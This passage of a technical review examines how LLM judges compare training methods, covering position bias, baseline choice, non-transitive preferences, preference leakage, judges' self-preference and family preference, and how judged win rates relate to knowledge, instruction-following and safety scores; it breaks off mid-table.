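| | A always first | B always first | Both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|
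| Wins for A | 146 | 66 | 66 |
| Wins for B | 54 | 134 | 54 |
| Ties | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| A's win rate, with a tie as half a win | 73% | 33% | 53% |

With a fixed order, either method can win, depending on whose answers come first. Judging both orders cancels the average bias, but the judgments still don't show which answer is better on the 80 close pairs. If A's answer was slightly better on 44 of them, A was better on 110 of the 200 prompts, or 55%, but the test gives 53%. Similar methods produce many close pairs, so the test loses the most information when comparing them.

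Randomizing the order for each prompt, as AlpacaEval does, also gives 53% on average, but its standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 for judging both orders. Judging both orders costs twice as much, and the same money would pay for judging 400 prompts once each in random order, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points. In general, adding prompts reduces the error more for the same money unless more than half the pairs flip, but a benchmark has a fixed number of prompts.

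Han and Kim's study of Arena battles also counted contradictory verdicts as ties. GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict in both orders in 78.5% of battles, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 83.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 85.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 89.4%. Depending on the judge, 12% to 22% of battles ended as ties, but no judge declared a tie in both orders in more than 1% of battles. Nearly all the ties therefore came from verdicts that changed with the order, although a human voter had picked a winner in every battle. Consistency also did not reliably predict agreement with people. Haiku was less consistent than Opus, but its ranking of the models was closer to the voters' ranking.

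The flip rate may be higher when the methods being compared are similar. In Norman and colleagues' study, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one model wrote both answers in each pair. JudgeBench questions are also harder, so similarity may not fully explain the difference.

### Instructions, baseline and prompts

Whoever runs a comparison also chooses the judge's instructions, the baseline and the prompts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) varied these parts of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and measured how well the new scores correlated with the standard ones. Changing the baseline or the instructions had the largest effect. Judging each pair of answers in only one order made very little difference, as did no longer asking the judge to write its own solution first. Both changes make the test much cheaper.

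Changing the prompts also had little effect on the ranking, even when Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's technical questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians. They infer that the scores depend only modestly on the subject, which is a problem for anyone choosing a model for medicine or law. But the models in the paper's Arena-Hard experiments range from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. If the models used to test the settings varied as widely, the correlations could stay high even while methods with similar scores swapped ranks.

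Results from Tang and Feng suggest that the choice of prompts can matter more when methods score close together. They applied 15 preference-optimisation methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on several sets of prompts. SimPO came sixth on Arena-Hard but thirteenth on 1,961 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback, the collection that supplied the training prompts. It led another method, CPO, by 2.2 points on Arena-Hard but trailed it by 8.5 on UltraFeedback. The baseline also changed, from GPT-4's answers on Arena-Hard to the dataset's preferred answers on UltraFeedback, so the prompts may not be the only cause.

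### A baseline that is too strong or too weak

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested the baseline separately. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, about 866,000 comparisons in total. They then checked how well using each model as the only baseline reproduced the ranking from all pairs.

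With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model. Its ranking put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full ranking. The worst baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, whose ranking put 21 pairs in a different order. Weak baselines also did badly. The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.18 in their Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, and the best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge.

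An extreme baseline makes many prompts less useful for comparing models. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts do little to show which of the other models is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two receive different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best baseline by this measure.

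They also calculated how many prompts a comparison needs. If one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, more than any of the usual benchmarks has. If each comparison were scored simply as a win or a loss, this split would produce a gap of 4.5 to 6 points in win rate, larger than AlphaPO's lead over SimPO.

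This problem is severe in some method papers. In the AlphaPO paper's Mistral setup, SimPO won 21.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons and AlphaPO won 21.7%. If each verdict were simply a win or a loss, their results could differ on at most 43% of the prompts, and only if they never won on the same prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise researchers who propose a new training method to compare it directly with its rival.

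### When preferences go in a circle

Comparing two methods directly can also give a different winner from comparing each with a baseline. In the Bradley-Terry model, every competitor has a single score, so the better of two methods has the higher expected win rate against any baseline. But a judge's preferences can be non-transitive, meaning that they can form a circle. The judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is more detailed, and C to A because C is better organised. With C as the baseline, B wins more than half its comparisons and A wins fewer than half, so B ranks higher even though the judge prefers A when comparing the two directly.

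*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 models on the AlpacaEval prompts for circles, in which the judge prefers model A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, three models of clearly different strength formed a circle on 4.0% of prompts, and three similar models did so on 8.5%. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21% to 23% whether or not the models were similar.

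These circles disappeared when Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all prompts and both orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. Consistent verdicts would have given GPT-4 Turbo the same 68% against Opus, but it won 72%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore looks 4 points better than GPT-4o when Opus is the baseline, even though the two draw when compared directly. Recent method papers report average gains of 2 points, half the size of this discrepancy.

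When each of the 20 models took a turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every resulting list. On average, 61% kept their rank between any two lists. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since models of nearly equal strength can easily swap places. Comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, after correcting for length. That increase means only about four more of the 190 model pairs matched the order from human votes, so the fixed baseline did limited damage to the leaderboard as a whole.

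Position bias causes some of the circles. GPT-4 Turbo produced 17% to 44% fewer circles when it judged each pair in both orders instead of one random order. But circles also occurred on prompts where swapping the answers changed none of the verdicts, so the judge must sometimes weigh qualities differently from one pair to the next. Adding a checklist to the instructions slightly reduced the number of circles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more circles, and allowing ties increased both.

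### The same methods under a second judge

Tang and Feng's paper offers a direct test of whether a ranking of training methods survives a change of judge. Their five new methods either learn from a ranking of several answers or replace the Bradley-Terry formula with a different model of choice. After evaluating the methods on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini, they repeated the evaluation of 14 of them with GPT-5-mini. The top eight on Llama-3-8B-Instruct under the first judge were:

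| Method | Win rate, GPT-4.1-mini | Rank | Win rate, GPT-5-mini | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows-RMJ-PO-Top-2 (new) | 37.2 | 1 | 25.8 | 4 |
| Mallows-RMJ-PO-Pairwise (new) | 36.5 | 2 | 27.4 | 1 |
| Mallows-RMJ-PO-Discrete (new) | 36.3 | 3 | 25.4 | 5 |
| MNL-PO-Top-2 (new) | 35.8 | 4 | 24.9 | 7= |
| MNL-PO-Discrete (new) | 35.6 | 5 | 25.1 | 6 |
| SimPO | 33.5 | 6 | 27.2 | 2 |
| DPO | 32.6 | 7 | 25.9 | 3 |
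| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | 32.3 | 8 | 24.9 | 7= |

When the judge changed from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5-mini, 13 of the 91 pairs among the 14 methods changed order and one became a tie, so the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7. In eight of the 13, SimPO or DPO overtook one of the new methods. All five new methods beat both SimPO and DPO under GPT-4.1-mini, but only one did under GPT-5-mini.

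The paper's leading method, Mallows-RMJ-PO-Top-2, went from 3.7 points ahead of SimPO to 1.4 points behind. Neither gap is large for a benchmark with 500 prompts, so the two methods may be about equally good. But the prompts were the same both times, and if the answers were also the same, the 5-point change came from the judging.

The broader pattern was more consistent across the two judges. Under both, the five new methods and the three that Tang and Feng count as special cases of their framework (DPO, R-DPO and SimPO) all beat the six older methods outside it. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the second judge scored only three methods and the untrained starting model, but the order stayed the same, with Mallows-RMJ-PO-Top-2 first, followed by DPO, SimPO and the starting model. Mallows-RMJ-PO-Top-2 led DPO by 1.0 point with GPT-4.1-mini and 1.6 with GPT-5-mini.

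## Do judges favour methods trained on their own outputs?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It may do little harm when every method being compared starts from the same model. In the AlphaPO comparison, both methods trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers it had written itself, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with its own. If GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers, both methods get lower win rates, but the difference between them hardly changes.

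The bias no longer cancels out when only one of the methods learns from the judge. Developers often have a strong model write example answers for SFT, pick the better answer in each training pair, or score answers during reinforcement learning. If the same model or a related one then acts as the judge, it may favour answers that resemble its own, even though it wrote none of them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this problem.

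### The preference leakage experiments

The paper distinguishes three ways the model that generated the training data can be related to the judge: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Li and colleagues then used SFT to train one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. Both were base models, so they had not already learned from another chat model's answers. The three models that wrote the training answers then compared the trained models, called students, in pairs on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

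Let W(s, j) be the win rate of student s according to judge j, and A(s) the average of that student's win rates under the two judges. If student 1 learned from judge 1 and student 2 from judge 2, then

leakage score = ½ × [ (W(1,1) − A(1)) / A(1) + (W(2,2) − A(2)) / A(2) ].

For example, if GPT-4o gives its own student a 62% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the score is 24%. The score equals the difference between the two judges' win rates, in percentage points, when the students are evenly matched, and is somewhat larger than this difference when they are not.

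| Data sources and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These effects are very large, but only when Gemini is one of the two models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave each other's students about the same win rates as their own, perhaps because they write alike or favour similar answers. The score can't show which judge is wrong, because it compares the two judges with each other and not with people. The 24-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could come from either judge or both.

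Li and colleagues tested the other kinds of relatedness on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between data source and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Source learned from the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Source learned from the judge, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
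| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a model trained on the judge's outputs wrote the answers used to train a new student. This extra generation barely weakened the judge's influence. In the family tests, the data still came from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the judges were related models. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were from the same series, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were from different series. The paper attributes the older models' low score to differences in architecture and training data. The older models are probably also noisier judges, and noise alone would lower the score because it pulls every win rate towards 50%.

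The score depended heavily on how the student learned from the judge. It was 23.6% with SFT and 5.2% with DPO. For the DPO test, Li and colleagues first trained Mistral on human-written examples, then sampled two answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better one. They see the lower score as consistent with earlier findings that models memorise less in pairwise training than in SFT. But the data differed too. The SFT students imitated text that the judge had written, while the DPO students only learned which answers the judge had chosen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

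The DPO scores, 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2, are also uncertain. In a third test, the model received no training and only saw four example answers in its prompt. The scores were −4.2% and −1.1%. If the true score in that test was zero, chance can move these scores by a few points.

Mixing the judge's answers with other training data lowered the leakage score roughly in proportion to the share of other data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which the leakage stopped. The smallest student models had the highest scores. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming and writing.

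### Does a judge need to recognise its own work?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favour their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those of the other models and people. The researchers asked each model in one prompt which summary was better, and in another which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

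The researchers had no human ratings of these summaries, but they could still detect bias. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's, they can't both be right. For each pair of models, the two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, whereas the total for unbiased judges would average 100%.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose linearly with accuracy. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship. This is consistent with recognition causing the preference, but the researchers acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it.

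Leakage does not seem to require judges to recognise their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. But a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The students had therefore picked up recognisable habits, which the judges could reward without being able to identify the student.

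### How much self-preference is deserved?

A judge that writes the best answers should often prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the score that a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a reference judgment of that answer's quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) needs no such judgment because it uses mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Its 11 judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and it examines the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

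The legitimate rate is the share of a judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was correct. The harmful rate is the share of its own mistakes that it preferred to a correct answer. For Qwen2.5-72B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the legitimate rate was 97% and the harmful rate was 86%. Both rates can be high because the model seldom made mistakes. If a judge is right on 96 of 100 pairs and always votes for itself, 96% of its votes are legitimate, but it has also voted for all four of its wrong answers.

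Stronger models had higher harmful rates, especially on mathematics and factual questions. They may be more biased towards themselves, or the few questions they get wrong may be hard to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and repeating the comparison with the same correct answer. A judge counts as biased towards itself only if it chooses its own wrong answers over correct ones more often than it chooses other models' wrong answers.

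| Judge | Factual questions, own mistake preferred | After subtracting the baseline | Mathematics, own mistake preferred | After subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 | 49.7% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 | 35.7% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 | 49.1% | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
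| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 | 21.4% | −3.8 |

Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference stayed statistically significant. On the news summaries from the Panickssery study, GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models' inferior ones, by 18 and 23 points on the two collections. However, a GPT-5.2 judge determined which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on its judgments.

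Roytburg and colleagues report that the baseline explains 89.6% of the measured bias. This figure seems to be an average of percentage reductions, many of them above 100% because the bias turned negative, so it understates the bias that remains in some judges. For Qwen2.5-72B, 20 of the 54 points of bias on mathematics remained, though this was measured on only 20 questions. In the Qwen family, the remaining bias on factual questions grew steadily with model size.

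The remaining bias may have causes other than favouritism towards the judge's own text. A judge that wrongly believes the answer is C will accept its own answer of C, but it has no reason to accept another model's D. The baseline treats these answers as equivalent because both are wrong. A strong judge's mistakes may also be more convincing than those of the weaker models that replace it in the baseline. In either case, the judge would still be unsafe for comparing training methods, since a student can copy its mistaken beliefs along with its style.

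### Are stronger judges more biased?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for self-preference on open-ended requests. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

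Self-preference is the share of pairs on which a judge picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of equally good answers by other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash picked its own answer on 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own on 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral.

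Yang and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that stronger models are often more biased. They found no clear correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. Of the 13 models that could reliably pick the better of two very unequal answers, six noticeably favoured their own answers, four favoured those of other models and three did neither.

The measure also makes weak judges look neutral, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers can't pick its own answer both times. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer in both orders on 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline, so its self-preference is almost exactly zero. But it was so inconsistent that its score could hardly have been far from zero.

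The baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a style, though it was meant to. In a pair of answers by two other models, either answer can be the one whose selection counts, so the baseline averages half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it favours. If LongCat favours long lists and also writes them, that preference counts as self-preference. This is not a serious flaw for comparing training methods, because a student that learned to write long lists from LongCat would benefit from the same preference.

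### Preference for relatives

The students in a comparison of methods are never the judge itself, so evidence about relatives is more relevant than evidence about a judge's own answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated both with a regression on human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then rated the answers too. Leaving out constants for the different qualities, the regression for judge j is

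judge's score = δ_j + β_j × human score + γ_j (if j wrote the answer) + λ (if a relative of j wrote it) + error.

Here δ_j captures how generous the judge is and β_j how closely it follows the human scores. After accounting for these, γ_j measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, about as large as the estimated self-preference.

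A weakness of this approach is that human scores are noisy. If they don't capture all of a real difference in quality, the regression counts the rest as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this, and they got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other model families.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) made their main estimate in *Who Judges Matters* without human scores. They had judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from all four, producing 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers. How much more a judge favours its own family's answers than the others' can reflect the quality of those answers rather than bias. By this measure, Qwen looks very biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

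Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's answers won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Judges' preference for their own family's answers was therefore 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Controlling for the verdicts on which two human raters agreed did not reduce this preference.

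Familiarity may explain much of this preference. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, and found that a typical token was about twice as probable in answers from the judge's own model family. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the coefficient for family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since the same features might make text both more predictable to the judge and more highly rated by it. But it suggests that leakage could occur without the judge recognising its own text, because training on a model's answers makes a student's text more like that model's, and so more predictable to it.

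The exact size of the effect is uncertain because these judges also gave contradictory verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which makes any preference look smaller. The preference was 21.1 points on the consistent pairs alone, but excluding the other pairs also changes the mix of judges and answers.

### Judges and their developers' models

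Han and Kim also looked for family preference in their study of Arena battles. The judges did not see the models' names. For each judge, they compared its score for each developer's models with the voters' score. A value of +10 means the judge scored that developer's models 10 points higher than the voters did.

| Judge (developer) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
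| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Han and Kim compare each judge's value for its own developer with its average for other developers. By this measure, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own developer's models, Haiku disfavours them, and Luna shows no clear preference. But all five judges rate Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than voters do, which makes most judges look more favourable to their own developer by comparison.

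Awuni and colleagues recommend reading the table by column, which leads to different conclusions. Flash-Lite rates Google's models higher than any other judge does, so it may well favour its own family. But the three Claude judges give Anthropic's models about +2 on average, while the two judges from other companies give them about +7. OpenAI's judge rates OpenAI's models lower than any other judge does. These averages are rough because there are only five judges, and Luna ran with reasoning turned off. Still, Haiku's preferences are much closer to Flash-Lite's than to Opus's, so knowing who made a judge is not enough to predict which models it will favour.

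Other recent evidence is also mixed. Arena's analysis of twelve judges found that most favoured their own answers and those of models in the same family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that uses three leading models as judges, found no strong tendency for them to report fewer failures in models from their own families. Its judges decided whether a response was acceptable, which is a narrower question than which of two answers is better and may leave less room for a judge's preferences to affect the verdict.

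### Which comparisons are exposed?

The safest comparison is between two loss functions trained on the same pairs, where neither the judge nor a related model wrote the answers or chose the preferred ones. AlphaPO and SimPO come close to meeting these conditions. Small reward models picked their training pairs, so the main remaining risk is that those reward models were themselves trained on GPT-4's preferences.

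If the judge chose the winning responses, training the methods on the same data does not guarantee that the bias cancels out. One method may follow the labels more closely than another and so learn more of the judge's preferences. A smaller β in DPO probably has this effect because it allows larger changes to the model. Li and colleagues did not measure this difference between methods, because their SFT and DPO students learned from different kinds of data.

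The risk of a biased comparison is greater when the methods use different data. Suppose GPT-4o labels the pairs for a new method, people label the pairs for the old one, and GPT-4o judges the result. In the DPO experiment, changing the judge moved the win rate by about 5 points. If each judge's bias accounted for half of that, GPT-4o's bias would add 2 to 3 points, slightly more than the average improvement in recent method papers. For SFT on answers the judge wrote, the same calculation gives about 12 points.

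Leakage can also hide an improvement. If a paper compares SFT on GPT-4o's answers with DPO on human preferences and uses GPT-4o as the judge, the bias favours SFT, so DPO could score lower even if it is the better method.

AlpacaFarm may contain an example of leakage from labels. PPO trained on the simulator's labels gained about ten points when the simulator judged the answers, but none when crowd workers did. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a reward model whose score kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. When a method uses the judge's scores as its reward, the two problems become the same, because training then directly maximises those scores.

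### Hiding names and rewriting answers

The model name attached to an output affects how judges rate it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material that carried none of the models' own writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences to use in a story, and did this 30 times. The models then rated one another's choices on a seven-point scale.

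Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own choices higher average scores. This preference disappeared after Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. They then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, whether or not the label was true, and the overall difference was 0.43 points.

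In a second test, on research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility. This is a reason to keep authorship out of the prompt when running a comparison, as the usual benchmarks already do. But hiding names does not remove the preferences found in the leakage experiments and in Han and Kim's study, because the judges there saw no names.

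Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-8B, remove distinctive style, formatting or wording from the students' answers while keeping the content. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed and to 9.8% when formatting was removed. For the students of Llama and Gemini, it fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% in both cases. Either some of the preference comes from something other than style and formatting, or the rewriting was incomplete. Rewriting also removes real differences between methods if one of them was meant to improve how the model writes.

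Li and colleagues tested several other remedies on human-labelled pairs in which GPT-4 judged answers from models trained on GPT outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer 17.8 points more often than it wrongly rejected it. A warning in the prompt did not reduce this gap, which was then 18.3 points, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. But Roytburg and colleagues, using a stricter baseline, got inconsistent results, and some Qwen judges became more biased.

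Adjusting the scores with a held-out set of examples worked best, reducing the 17.8 points to 7.3. Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's scores, which requires human scores for some of the answers. Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner on each of five qualities and go with the majority. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four models, but most of the reduction came from LongCat.

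### Would an unrelated judge help?

Using a judge that did not help produce the training data removes the most direct route for leakage. But it is hard to establish that a judge is independent of that data, because developers often don't disclose what they trained their models on. A model from another company may have trained on the same GPT-4o answers as the student, and the inheritance experiment suggests that such indirect links can matter almost as much as direct ones.

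Unrelated judges also favour some models over others. Luna rated Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than voters did, a larger gap than for any Anthropic judge. Mixing judges from several families can balance these preferences, but the result then depends on the mix. Awuni and colleagues found that panels with one judge from the same family as a competing model gave a different outcome from a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons.

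Agreement between two companies' judges doesn't rule out leakage either. If a researcher had trained Mistral on GPT-4o's answers and used Llama 3.3 to check GPT-4o's verdicts, the win rate would hardly have changed, and the result would have looked sound. With Gemini as the second judge, the win rate would have changed by roughly 24 points. The researcher would need human votes on the same answers to tell which check was misleading.

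## Does winning with a judge mean better alignment?

Human votes can show which of two judges better predicts what people choose, but not whether the chosen answers are true or safe. A voter may prefer a confident answer containing a false claim to a hesitant correct one, and a judge that predicts this vote is counted as correct. Papers on training methods usually claim more than that people prefer a model's answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., ICLR 2025) points to abstracts that promise better instruction following, less harm or better reasoning, mostly based on benchmarks scored by language model judges. Of the 19 papers on training data and methods it reviewed, eight relied on such judges alone in their main text.

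Feuer and colleagues also compared how several leaderboards score eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with Arena-Hard, and 0.68 and 0.65 with Chatbot Arena's human votes. With eight models, any correlation below about 0.71 could be due to chance, so the exact values mean little. But the human votes also seem to differ from the answer keys, so a judge that imitated voters perfectly would differ from the answer keys too.

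### Three tests instead of one verdict

Feuer and colleagues measure alignment without a judge's preferences, using the common formula that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They count a model as more helpful than another if it does significantly better on tests of instruction following, more honest if it does better on tests of world knowledge, and more harmless if it does better on safety tests. A model is better aligned if it does better on all three. Often neither model meets this definition, because training can improve one score and lower another.

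Their benchmark, SOS-Bench, contains 152,380 questions from 19 existing test collections. About 129,000 of these concern safety, 22,550 world knowledge and only 740 instruction following. The researchers used Llama-3-8B models that they or others had fine-tuned on three sets of example answers. They tested each model before and after DPO on UltraFeedback pairs.

| SFT data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
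|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score, from 18.0 to 40.8, while its world knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The margin of error for world knowledge is about 0.5 points, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the fall. None of the changes in instruction following is significant, given a margin of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model's safety score rose by 5.0 points, far more than its margin of 0.3. With safety up and world knowledge down, the model became neither better nor worse aligned by the paper's definition.

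An appendix compares five preference-optimisation methods on the UltraChat model, which is closer to what a method paper does. Three of the methods are new to this report. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no frozen copy of the model.

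| Method | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| R-DPO | 13.6 | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| SFT only | 4.4 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |

(The two tables disagree about the UltraChat models. DPO's safety score is 48.5 in one and 46.8 in the other, and the SFT model's Arena-Hard score is 9.2 in one and 4.4 in the other.)

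The five methods rank in the same order on world knowledge and instruction following, and in almost the reverse order on Arena-Hard (Spearman correlation −0.9). Five methods is a very small sample, but a correlation this negative would arise by chance only about one time in 24. Someone choosing by the judge's scores would pick IPO, which has the lowest scores for world knowledge and instruction following. ORPO has the highest scores on those two tests but the lowest safety score. All five methods at least doubled the SFT model's judged score, but none beat it on all three tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety.

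### Does style decide the verdict?

Feuer and colleagues rewrote the Arena-Hard instructions so that the judge compared the answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. They used four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and measured how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores.

| Criterion | Average correlation with the overall score |
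|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
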